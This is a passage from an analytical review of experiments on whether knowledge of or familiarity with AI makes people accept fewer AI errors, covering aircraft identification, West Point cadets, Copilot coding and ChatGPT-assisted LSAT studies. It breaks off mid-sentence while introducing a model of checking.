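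## Whether people who know more about AI accept fewer of its errors

If understanding AI protects people from automation bias, as the 2023 military declaration assumes, people who know more about AI should accept fewer of its errors. Researchers have tested this by measuring what participants know about AI and then giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong. But they cannot assign years of learning at random, so informed and uninformed participants may also differ in other ways, such as their skill at the task.

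### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. About 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn released the study as a preprint in June 2023 and published it in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

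Participants identified aircraft by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds with feedback on their answers. In the next ten rounds, they had ten seconds, and later seven, to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. After their first answer, a supposed team member offered its own identification. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

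Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it contradicted the first answer in only about half of the rounds. If participants switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in nearly half of those rounds.

Horowitz and Kahn's "AI background index" gives familiarity and experience a weight of two fifths each, and knowledge one fifth. Experience was measured by whether people could program and whether they had used applications they recognised as AI, and knowledge by two quiz questions. If each part runs from 0 to 1, somebody who failed both questions could still score 0.8, so the index mostly measures exposure to AI.

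The two quiz questions, which Kahn and colleagues later printed, are about vocabulary. One asks which of several statements are correct, for example that machine learning is a type of AI. The other asks what types of AI there are, and the expected answer is evidently "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning", which are three ways of training a system. Neither question is about when or how AI systems make mistakes. Only 25 of 9,016 members of the public answered both completely correctly, so Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge a smaller weight.

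They expected to find a beginner's bubble, in which people with no background distrust AI, people with a little over-rely on it, and people with a lot rely on it about as much as they should. The table gives the switching rates that their statistical models predict for rounds with AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
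| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |

All four rows rise and then fall, as predicted. The rise is largest for familiarity, and even the most familiar people switched slightly more than the least familiar. But the options that Kahn and colleagues printed for this measure go beyond having heard of AI. They include following AI news closely, formal education or work relating to AI, and extensive experience in AI research, so a high score could indicate expertise.

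The fall in the knowledge row is hard to interpret because only 25 people had full marks. Each had ten rounds, about 44% of them with AI advice, so together they made only about 110 relevant decisions.

### Where the curve turns

The rates for the index come from a logistic regression, a model of the log-odds of an event. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If x is a person's index and everything else is held constant, the preprint's coefficients give

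log-odds of switching at x = log-odds at 0 + 1.289x − 1.547x²

The curve peaks where its slope, 1.289 − (2 × 1.547)x, equals zero, which is at x = 1.289 / 3.094, or about 0.42. The average index was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and three quarters of the values lay below about 0.31. Well over three quarters of the participants were therefore on the rising part of the curve, where more background goes with more switching.

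The other points on the curve follow from the same formula and the reported rate of 20% at an index of 0.

| AI background index | Position in the sample | Predicted switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest | 20% |
| 0.23 | Average | 24% |
| 0.31 | Three quarters of people are below | 24% |
| 0.42 | Turning point | 25% |
| 0.53 | Two standard deviations above average | 24% |
| 0.83 | Four standard deviations above average | 20% |
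| 0.86 | Highest observed | 19% |
| 1.00 | Nobody | 16% |

The model predicts 16% switching at an index of 1.0, but nobody scored that high. Horowitz and Kahn give the highest observed score as 0.86 in their summary statistics and 0.900 in their text, and the model predicts about 19% for both. Within the observed range, the fall from the peak is therefore about six percentage points rather than nine. People with the highest scores switched about as often as people who scored zero. The model predicts less switching than at zero only for scores above 0.83, which hardly anyone had.

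Horowitz and Kahn also plotted the unadjusted average switching rates, and this graph fits their theory better. Switching peaks near the average index, then declines and levels out beyond 0.31. They attribute the difference between the two curves to the additional variables in the regression, such as country, education and attitudes to AI. The regression also uses less data, with 26,214 rounds of AI advice compared with 39,903 in a simpler model in the same paper. Most of the loss is probably because many participants did not give a political position or a full set of opinions about AI. If people who knew little about AI were more likely to answer "don't know", the regression lost many people at the low end of the curve.

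A regression with a squared term always produces a curve of this general shape. The term can be statistically significant even when the true pattern rises and then flattens, because a parabola fits a flattening curve better than a straight line does. Showing a real decline would require a separate estimate for people above the turning point, and the sample had few of them. The evidence is stronger for the rise from no background to an average one, because that range covers most of the sample. In the published article's abstract, Horowitz and Kahn still describe the full pattern, from aversion through automation bias to a levelling off.

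### Switching towards right and wrong advice

These switching rates combine changes towards right and wrong advice, so a person at the peak of the curve may have accepted more corrections as well as more errors. The rates also don't show whether 16%, 20% or 25% is the appropriate amount of switching. On a question with two answers, advice that is right half the time is no more accurate than a coin toss, so participants would have lost nothing by ignoring it. But the researchers told many of them that the adviser had been extensively tested, and following such an adviser would normally be sensible.

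Most participants also had little ability to judge the advice. In the practice rounds they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Kahn and colleagues explain that in the harder half of the test rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could confirm the identification by looking. In those rounds, knowing more about AI could make participants more or less willing to defer to the advice, but it couldn't help them tell which advice was wrong.

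One graph in the preprint's appendix separates good switches from bad ones. Of the switches between right and wrong answers, Horowitz and Kahn calculated the share that went from wrong to right. Among people who had scored below 60% in practice, this share rose from around 50% at the lowest levels of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest. Random switching would produce a share of roughly 50% for people whose first answers are right half the time. The increase suggests that people with more AI background in this group were better at judging when to switch, which the overall switching rates cannot show.

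This is the study's most encouraging result for advocates of AI literacy, but it is weak evidence. Few people scored high on the index, and the graph includes only the ones who did badly in practice and then switched. It leaves out cases where people rejected correct advice. People with more AI background may also have been more attentive or better at recognising patterns, which would improve their choices regardless of what they knew about AI.

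### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered a small amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

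The cadets knew much more about AI. About 14% answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.28% of the original public sample. Their background index averaged 0.41, against 0.25 for the young public sample. Kahn and colleagues had changed the index for both groups, giving knowledge, familiarity and experience equal weight and counting a science or engineering degree as experience.

The error analysis covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check an aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and members of the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the advice was right. In a regression limited to wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Those rates are closer to a measure of over-reliance, though they still include rounds in which the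 participant's first answer was already wrong and the advice agreed with it. By either calculation, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that whatever protected cadets against errors did not make them more willing to accept corrections. Their totals don't support that conclusion, because they seem to include every easy round with AI advice, even when the advice agreed with the person's first answer and so there was nothing to correct. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 45% of rounds overall, which gives roughly 1,580 rounds, close to the reported total of 1,592.

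The AI's advice was correct in about half of these rounds. If cadets "rejected" correct advice in 44.4% of all rounds, they did not switch in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. They probably had no reason to switch in most of those rounds, because their first answer was already correct. The published coding defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft and then received the same answer from the AI would count as having rejected its advice.

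Cadets may therefore have made better use of right advice than the public, although both groups switched to it in about a tenth of the rounds that offered it. During practice, cadets answered correctly 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the rounds with right advice were as accurate as in practice, cadets had a mistake to correct in 23% of those rounds and the public in 48%. Cadets would then have corrected nearly half of their mistakes and the public about a fifth. These estimates are rough, since first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure, but they show that the study has not established that the two groups under-relied on advice equally.

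The regression also found no clear link between AI background and errors after controlling for group. The coefficient for the background index was 0.069 (standard error 0.116), with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.30, so the data are compatible with a modest effect in either direction. A West Point cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of a similar member of the public (coefficient −0.937). The model had no squared term for background, so it could not have detected errors rising and then falling as background increased.

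The earlier curve cannot account for most of the gap either. Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets were further along it, towards good calibration. But the curve peaks at 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41, or about 0.39 with the original weights and the new definition of experience. The curve predicts that people near the peak switch slightly more than a group averaging 0.25. The cadets switched less, in 14% of all rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the young public sample.

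### Why the cadets may have done better

Kahn and colleagues favour education as the explanation but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets to work with AI tools, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was the relationship between humans and machines in war. The cadets also knew that they might have to use such systems in combat, which gave them a reason to think about the limits of AI before the experiment.

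Some of the cadets' answers fit this account. They were more likely than the young public to say that AI has many beneficial uses, but less likely to agree that it is more accurate than humans. They also considered how well tested an adviser was. According to the rates in the paper's text, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training. This difference in testing had almost no effect on the public sample. Considering it would be useful with real equipment, but it could not help cadets find errors in the experiment, because the researchers had randomly assigned right and wrong advice to both kinds of adviser.

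A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the young public sample got 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. A person who can see that an aircraft has enemy wings has good reason to reject advice that it is friendly, whatever they know about AI. If so, the experiment mostly measured domain knowledge, or at least attention to the instructions.

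The regression included practice accuracy, which did not predict errors. But practice accuracy was a very imprecise measure of skill, because each person had only five practice rounds. If everybody in the public sample had guessed, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.22 in their scores. The actual standard deviation was 0.25, so roughly four fifths of the variance could be luck. Adjusting for such a score removes little of the influence of skill. The rest is likely to show up as an effect of belonging to the West Point group, since the cadets were much better on average.

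Selection could also explain the difference. West Point admits applicants partly on academic grounds, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were 72% male, while the comparison group was 43% male and came from nine countries. The regression adjusts for age and sex but not for country, motivation or general ability. Bonus credit for completing the survey may also have led cadets to take it more seriously than members of an online panel would.

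The two groups also took part three years apart, the public sample in 2022, when few people had used a conversational chatbot, and the cadets in 2025, when such systems were common. Kahn and colleagues respond that the aircraft task does not depend on technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed greatly, but they accept that wider exposure to AI tools explains some of the cadets' higher index. Ordinary students in 2025 might have been more cautious than the students of 2022 for the same reason. Comparing cadets with other American students in the same year would remove that difference, and testing cadets before and after their AI instruction would test the claim about education much more directly.

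### Clinicians choosing antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs et al., 2021) examined how clinicians chose antidepressants when given recommendations from a machine-learning system. The protocol for a later experiment, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, reports that clinicians who described themselves as unfamiliar with AI were seven times more likely to align their decisions with the recommendations than those familiar with it.

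If the unfamiliar clinicians were seven times as likely to follow a recommendation, the familiar ones could have followed no more than one in seven. The figure probably compares odds rather than probabilities. If the familiar clinicians followed 40% of recommendations, seven times the odds would mean that the unfamiliar ones followed about 82%, which is still a very large gap.

However, this is a gap in agreement with the system, so it shows that clinicians unfamiliar with AI were more open to the system's influence, but not whether they were worse at recognising its mistakes. Familiarity was also self-reported. Psychiatrists who prescribe antidepressants every day might both have read more about such systems and need their advice less. If so, part of the apparent effect of familiarity with AI would come from experience with the drugs.

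This result is the opposite of the rising part of the aircraft curve, where people with more background followed AI advice more. The two may be compatible. Most members of the public could barely identify the aircraft, so learning to regard AI as useful gave them a reason to defer to it. A doctor who already has a treatment in mind can compare it with the AI's recommendation, and may use knowledge of AI mainly as a reason to trust their own judgement.

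### Programmers and invented column names

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) compared responses to good and bad advice from an LLM. This is the experiment whose protocol cites the clinicians. The journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* (BISE) accepted the protocol as a registered report, meaning that referees assessed the method before the researchers collected any data (BISE, *Registered Reports*). This makes it harder for researchers to choose their hypotheses or analyses after seeing the results.

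The protocol called for at least 550 Americans with programming skills to complete three short Python tasks. Participants wrote their own code, saw GitHub Copilot's code for the same task, and could then revise their work. Afterwards they learned how well their code and Copilot's had performed on hidden tests. In the first and third tasks, everyone saw good code from Copilot. In the second, one group saw good code and another saw bad code containing variables that Copilot had made up.

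One example task was to remove rows with missing values from a table of job advertisements. The bad advice resembled the good advice but also named the columns "Location", "Industry" and "Sector". Copilot could not see the data file, so it guessed the column names. Participants could see an image of the data. Somebody who knew that Copilot had no access to the file would know to check the column names against the image, which would take only a few seconds.

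AI literacy is more likely to help under these conditions, because people who know why the system errs also know where to look for errors. Leffrang and colleagues found that participants with more AI literacy took less advice, whether good or bad, but the reduction was larger for bad advice. In signal detection terms, this suggests that they were better at telling good advice from bad and also had a higher threshold for accepting any advice. The researchers describe this mistrust as both beneficial and detrimental.

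The effect may be small. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the AI vendor OwnYourAI's summary of the journal article, reports that among 542 programmers, advice-taking was 3.5% lower for each additional standard deviation of AI literacy. If this second-hand figure is right, two programmers who differed by two standard deviations, a wide gap, would differ by only about 7% in how much advice they took. The summary also reports that advice-taking was 5.6% lower when the advice was bad than when it was good, so participants in general seem to have adopted much of the bad code.

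It is hard to tell from the measure of advice-taking how many errors people accepted. Because the answers were code rather than numbers, the researchers planned to calculate the weight of advice from how similar the first code, the advice and the final code were as text. A programmer who copied Copilot's whole line but deleted the three invented columns would have caught the mistake, yet would still score as having taken most of the advice. Another programmer might take little of the advice but copy the part that was wrong. The researchers also planned to analyze whether the final code worked, which comes closer to measuring accepted errors.

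AI literacy was also hard to separate from programming skill. The researchers regard coding knowledge as one aspect of AI literacy and acknowledge that it can help people notice errors before they receive feedback. They planned to adjust for participants' self-rated programming ability and the quality of their first attempts. Under the protocol, participants "report" their AI literacy on a scale by Weber and colleagues (2023), so the result may concern either tested knowledge or self-rated literacy.

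Despite these reservations, the experiment is better evidence than the aircraft study that knowledge of AI can make people more selective, because it compares good and bad advice directly and participants had a practical way to discover the error. But the participants could already program. Someone who had never worked with a data table might know that LLMs invent things and still not think to compare column names.

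### Willingness to use AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across several studies that consumers with lower AI literacy were generally more willing to use AI. People with lower literacy were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. The link between lower literacy and willingness to use AI was weaker for tasks that do not seem to require such qualities. A higher opinion of AI's abilities did not explain the link.

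This does not show that people who know less about AI accept more of its errors, because being willing to use a system, or using it often, is different from accepting its errors. A novelist might happily ask a chatbot for plot ideas and reject nearly all of them. An accountant who dislikes AI might use it once, under pressure from an employer, and copy a wrong figure without checking it.

People who are more willing to use AI tend to encounter more of its errors. The number of errors someone accepts is the number of outputs they receive, multiplied by the share that are wrong and by the person's rate of over-reliance, which is the share of wrong outputs they accept. Suppose one user asks a chatbot 200 questions a month and another asks 50, 10% of the answers are wrong, and both users accept half of the wrong ones. The first accepts ten errors a month and the second accepts two or three, although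 they are equally good at spotting mistakes. If lower literacy leads people to use AI more, it could increase the harm from errors without increasing their rate of over-reliance.

Seeing AI as magical could also make people less likely to check its output. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a program that predicts text can ask what information it lacked, as the more literate programmers could with Copilot, while a user who has no idea how it works has no obvious place to start. But someone amazed that a machine can write a convincing legal letter may still ask a solicitor to read it, particularly if they do not think the machine is especially capable. Testing whether awe increases over-reliance would require showing people right and wrong outputs and recording which ones they accept.

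## Self-rated AI literacy and overconfidence

People who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI may be too sure of the work they do with it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked people to solve logic problems with ChatGPT and then estimate how many they had got right. Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI highly overestimated their scores more than others did. *Computers in Human Behavior* published a later version of this preprint in October 2025 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a press release from the Finnish research institute HIIT.

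Concluding that literate people also accept more of AI's errors requires assuming that self-ratings reflect knowledge and that people who overestimate their scores accept more wrong answers.

### Scores and estimates

In the preprint's first study, 246 people in the United States solved 20 problems from the LSAT. They had to send ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, at least one prompt about each problem before answering it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated their total score. The researchers measured metacognitive accuracy by subtraction:

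overestimate = estimated score − actual score

Someone who estimates 17 and scores 13 has an overestimate of 4. An overestimate of 0 means the estimate was right, and a negative one means the person did better than they thought.

In the second study, with 452 people, one group had ChatGPT and the other had no AI. The researchers promised a bonus for estimates close to the real score, in case participants in the first study had not bothered to think about their estimates.

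| | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score (of 20) | 13.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 16.5 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Average overestimate | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT clearly helped participants in the first study. They solved about 3.5 more problems on average than an earlier sample of 3,543 people, who averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 correct answers over 100 runs, so participants would on average have done slightly better by copying its answers.

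The second study does not support the press release's title. People without AI overestimated their scores as much as people with it, even though both groups could expect the same bonus. The first study suggested that using AI roughly doubled this overestimation, but its comparison group came from a separate, older study.

Part of the same team has since found overestimation with newer models. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten LSAT problems, chosen so that the AI answered half of them correctly. People who saw just the AI's answers solved 6.2 problems on average and thought they had solved 7.9. Those who first read a model's full reasoning solved 5.5 but also thought they had solved 7.9. People's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations of about .07 to .10. The researchers did not give participants an AI literacy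 questionnaire, so this study cannot show whether people with higher AI literacy overestimate more.

People do not always overestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-item final test. In all five conditions, with and without AI, the average prediction was 0.5 to 0.9 items too low.

### Which self-ratings went with overestimation

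Participants who used ChatGPT in the 2025 studies also completed SNAIL, a 31-item self-rating questionnaire for non-experts. It gives separate scores for technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. The table lists each score's correlations with the other measures, first for study 1 and then for study 2. At these sample sizes, correlations of about .13 or more in either direction are statistically significant.

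| Correlation with | Technical understanding | Critical appraisal | Practical application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate | .21 / .20 | .10 / .14 | .05 / .09 |
| Estimated score | .17 / .18 | .14 / .21 | .10 / .19 |
| Actual score | −.06 / −.04 | .06 / .08 | .06 / .12 |
| Average confidence | .13 / .21 | .25 / .14 | .24 / .22 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong | −.10 / −.21 | .03 / −.12 | .05 / −.15 |

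Only self-rated technical understanding predicted overestimation in both studies. A correlation of .2 accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people. In the first study, someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding would have overestimated their score by about 4.3 points, and someone one standard deviation below average by about 2.7. Both would have been far too optimistic, and the difference of about 1.6 points between them is smaller than either person's error.

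People with high technical self-ratings also did not score noticeably worse. They gave higher estimates for much the same results.

The last row of the table reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person felt more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give .5, and participants averaged .62 in both studies. This measure is closer to discrimination than the overestimate is, although it concerns people's own final answers rather than the AI's output. In the second study, the higher people rated their technical understanding, the less well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. That could matter in practice, because people who feel equally sure of every answer cannot tell which to check. However, the corresponding correlation in the first study was too small to rule out chance.

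### Knowledge or a confident manner

A general tendency to rate oneself highly would produce most of this pattern. A confident person would agree with flattering statements about their technical understanding, expect a high score and report high confidence, whether or not they knew more about AI. The researchers list self-reported literacy as a limitation and note that people with little knowledge may overrate their expertise. Self-ratings agree only weakly with tests of AI knowledge, so a high self-rating doesn't reliably show that someone is AI literate.

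Participants completed SNAIL after working on the 20 problems and estimating their scores. Someone who had just spent 40 minutes with ChatGPT and believed they had done very well might also rate their understanding of AI more generously because of that experience.

The researchers did not give SNAIL to the group without AI, which would have tested the confidence explanation. If people with high self-ratings overestimate their scores even when they work without AI, the correlation has little to do with AI. Welsch's conclusion would be much stronger if scores on a knowledge test predicted overestimation after adjusting for general confidence.

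### What became of the Dunning–Kruger effect

On LSAT problems, the weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. The effect at first seemed to persist when people used ChatGPT. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 but estimated 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5. The highest-scoring group scored 16 and estimated 17.7, an overestimate of 1.7.

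Chance can produce such a gap, however. People who have bad luck on a test score below their usual level, so a reasonable estimate of their ability looks like an overestimate. Fernandes and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model. If θ is a person's skill and Φ converts skill into the expected share of right answers, then

actual share right = Φ(θ)

estimated share right = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

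Here b is the bias that everyone in a group shares, and σ determines how closely estimates follow skill. When σ is 1, estimates rise in step with skill. When σ is above 1, estimates vary less than skill does, so weak performers overestimate most, and very strong ones may underestimate.

For the earlier sample without AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. With these values, someone with the skill to get 16% of problems right would expect to get 33%, and someone able to get 84% right would expect only 76%. With ChatGPT, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01, and the corresponding estimates are 29% and 92%. Both people now overestimate their performance, whereas in the usual effect the strong performer underestimates it.

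In the second study, σ was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without. The 95% interval for the ChatGPT group was 0.93 to 1.36, so a weak Dunning–Kruger effect may remain. The researchers also suggest that, because ChatGPT did much of the work for everyone, it may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they did.

HIIT's description of the literacy result as a reversal of the Dunning–Kruger effect is misleading, because the effect concerns people's skill at the task they are judging. Participants who rated their AI literacy highly were no better at the task, so their overestimation does not show that skilled people have become the most overconfident.

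### From an overestimated score to an accepted error

Overestimating a score is different from accepting a wrong answer. In the second study, the group without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 points even though they had no AI output to accept. Two ChatGPT users could also accept the same six wrong answers and both score 14, while one estimates 14 and the other 19. Their over-reliance would be identical, but their metacognitive accuracy would be very different.

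Fernandes and colleagues analysed scores, estimates and confidence but did not calculate over-reliance, and the scores are only weak evidence of it. If people with high self-ratings had accepted many more wrong answers and no more right ones, they should have scored lower, but they hardly did. If they had accepted more of ChatGPT's answers overall, though, the additional right answers could have made up for the additional errors. ChatGPT was right on about two thirds of the problems, so participants who copied every answer would have scored as well as the average participant or slightly better.

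There is some evidence against the claim that literate people accept more errors. In the programming experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, people with more AI literacy took less of Copilot's advice, especially when it was bad. If their literacy was also self-rated, the experiment that recorded responses to bad advice found the opposite of what the overconfidence result seems to imply.

### What the chat logs reveal about checking

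In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants sent 11,944 prompts, an average of 2.4 per problem. According to the press release, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. Both can be true if a minority of users sent most of the additional prompts.

About three quarters of the prompts were copies or near copies of the problem. The other 3,074 prompts, about 0.6 per problem, included questions about particular answer options, requests for clarification, questions about how sure ChatGPT was, and simple greetings. So for many problems, participants pasted in the text, read the reply and asked nothing further.

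The logs do not record what people worked out in their heads, so somebody who pasted a problem and then reasoned through it for two minutes would look the same in them as somebody who copied the answer immediately. In the second study, people with ChatGPT took about 52 minutes on average, and those without it took 25. Typing, waiting for replies and completing SNAIL explain some of the difference, but it seems unlikely that everyone copied the answers without thinking about them. Asking ChatGPT a second question is also a poor check if it repeats the same mistake.

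The claim that most users trusted ChatGPT blindly is based on participants' own accounts of how they used it. Of the 246 participants, 145 described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in questions without assessing the answers. Another 53 said they used it only to verify answers they had reached on their own.

The 53 people who described checking seem to have averaged 13.3 correct answers, barely more than the heavy users' 13.0. The preprint's table lists their average as 10.5, but 53 whole-number scores cannot average exactly 10.5. The 13.302 in the next row does fit a group of 53, so the researchers probably swapped the two rows. If so, the people who described checking gained very little from it. They may have missed most of ChatGPT's errors, or rejected nearly as many right answers as wrong ones.

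### Two kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence can lead people to rely on AI too little or too much, depending on what they are overconfident about. A tax adviser who overrates her own knowledge may dismiss a chatbot's correct objection to her calculation. A colleague who overrates a return he prepared with the chatbot may file it without checking it, and so accept any errors the chatbot made.

Participants in the first ChatGPT study showed signs of both. After the test, they estimated on average that they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, about two more than the earlier sample solved, and that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 on its own, about four more than it did. A few impossible answers probably distorted the ChatGPT average, but the averages were similar, at 17.7 and 18.0, in the two score groups whose answers were not widely scattered.

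People therefore correctly believed that they had done slightly worse with ChatGPT than it would have done alone, but they overestimated how well it would have done. Their estimate of 17.7 out of 20 implies an error rate of about 11%, when the real rate was 32%. Someone who thinks errors are that rare has much less reason to spend time looking for them. Teaching people the real error rate on such problems would correct this belief, but rating one's own technical understanding of AI highly evidently does not mean that someone knows that rate.

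### Overrating oneself and rejecting advice

The best-known evidence on the other kind of overconfidence comes from He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*. They recruited 314 people online and analysed the answers of the 249 who passed every attention check. Participants answered logical reasoning questions with four options each, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. They completed two batches of six questions, and the advice was wrong on two questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

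The researchers divided participants by whether they underestimated, correctly estimated or overestimated their score on the first batch.

| First batch | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the advice was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
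| Kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated themselves switched their answers less often and missed most of the corrections the AI offered. He et al. conclude that overestimating one's own competence leads to under-reliance on AI.

The last row complicates this conclusion. Taken literally, it means that overconfident people gave up right answers for wrong advice 73% of the time but accepted right corrections only 27% of the time, which is hard to believe. Each batch contained only two pieces of wrong advice, and many people probably had no right first answer in either case. For them, the formula divides zero by zero, so the averages depend on how the researchers scored those people. The row is too uncertain to show whether overconfident people also over-relied.

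A more serious problem is that the grouping partly depends on the result it is meant to explain. Suppose two people both estimate that they got four answers right. The one who follows good advice gets five right and has underestimated herself, while the one who ignores it gets three right and has overestimated himself. Rejecting good advice therefore makes people look overconfident even if they rate themselves no higher than those who follow it. Participants also gave their estimates after seeing the advice, so the estimates do not measure only how well they thought they could do alone.

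He and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schaffer and colleagues that supports the same idea. People who considered themselves very familiar with a task reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less. Familiarity with the task is not calculated from the final score, so this result is not circular in the same way. A cleaner test of logical reasoning would ask people to estimate their unaided score before they see any advice, then record which advice they reject.

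### A tutorial that corrects self-assessment

Half of the participants in the experiment by He and colleagues also received a tutorial between the two batches. It consisted of four questions with AI advice, which was right on two and wrong on two. After each final decision, participants learned the correct answer, which gave them evidence about their own accuracy as well as the AI's. If they had chosen wrongly, they also read the researchers' explanation of why the correct answer was right and theirs was not.

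Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates of their own scores fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But better self-assessment did not consistently lead to better use of advice. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among the 50 people who had overestimated themselves, a change that could be due to chance. They corrected more of their wrong answers and kept more of their right ones, although neither improvement met the researchers' strict threshold for significance. Among the 37 who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made this group feel superior to the AI.

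Regression to the mean could also explain this change. People who underestimated themselves on the first batch had often scored unusually well, and those who overestimated themselves had often scored unusually badly. On six new questions, both groups would tend to move towards the overall average of 57% even without a tutorial. This before-and-after test included only people who had taken the tutorial, so it cannot separate the tutorial's effect from luck.

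Some participants in the experiment saw the same four questions without any feedback, which allowed a fairer comparison. On the second batch, He and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance between people with and without the tutorial. A similar lesson could therefore make people more realistic about their own performance without reducing the number of AI errors they accept.

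### Student writers who describe their own reliance

Hossain links AI literacy to how students rely on LLMs for academic writing, a measure closer to everyday use. In the survey of 382 undergraduates, he distinguished four types of reliance. Strategic users (34.3%) set their own goals and verify output. Instrumental users (30.9%) give the LLM limited jobs, such as revising a sentence. Dialogic users (30.4%) develop ideas in conversation with it but keep control of the argument. Dependent users (4.5%) hand over whole writing tasks with little oversight.

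Hossain reports that AI literacy predicted which type of user a student was, with more literate students more likely to be strategic users. Beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI predicted how much students relied on it. These findings suggest that literacy changes how people use an LLM without necessarily making them use it less. In the interviews, students described moving from dependent towards strategic use as they gained experience.

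But the survey measured both literacy and reliance by self-report, on the same seven-point scale of agreement. The core literacy items cover evaluating output and detecting errors, and half of the strategic reliance items also cover critically evaluating output. A student who reports checking AI output in one part of the survey will probably report something similar in the other, so some of the association between literacy and strategic use would appear even if neither affected what students accept. The dependent group, which matters most for uncritical acceptance, contained only about 17 students.

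Such answers can show how students see their own habits and which ones they are willing to admit. A student may not want to tell a university researcher that an LLM wrote her essay. Another may sincerely report that he verifies everything, because he never discovered the errors he missed. The wording of a questionnaire can also affect the results. In Hossain's study, strategic users scored lowest on writing outcomes, which he attributes to items that asked what students had achieved by using AI. Students who limited AI's role had less to report, whatever the quality of their writing.

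Self-reported habits can still be useful if researchers check them against behaviour. People with higher scores on the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task, but in a French classroom study self-reports did not predict behaviour. Hossain's types would need a similar test. Researchers could plant invented citations and false claims in an LLM-written draft, give the same draft to strategic and dependent users, and count how many of each type of error remained in the essays they handed in.

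## Whether frequent use of AI leads people to check less

Someone who has used a chatbot every working day for a year has usually seen it give many right answers. Such a person can check less without being careless. On the cost-benefit account of checking, looking for an error makes sense only when one is likely enough, and a long run of right answers is evidence that errors are rare.

### How a run of right answers ends checking

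Suppose an accountant checks a chatbot's answers only while she thinks that more than 5% of them are wrong. She estimates the error rate with a simple formula:

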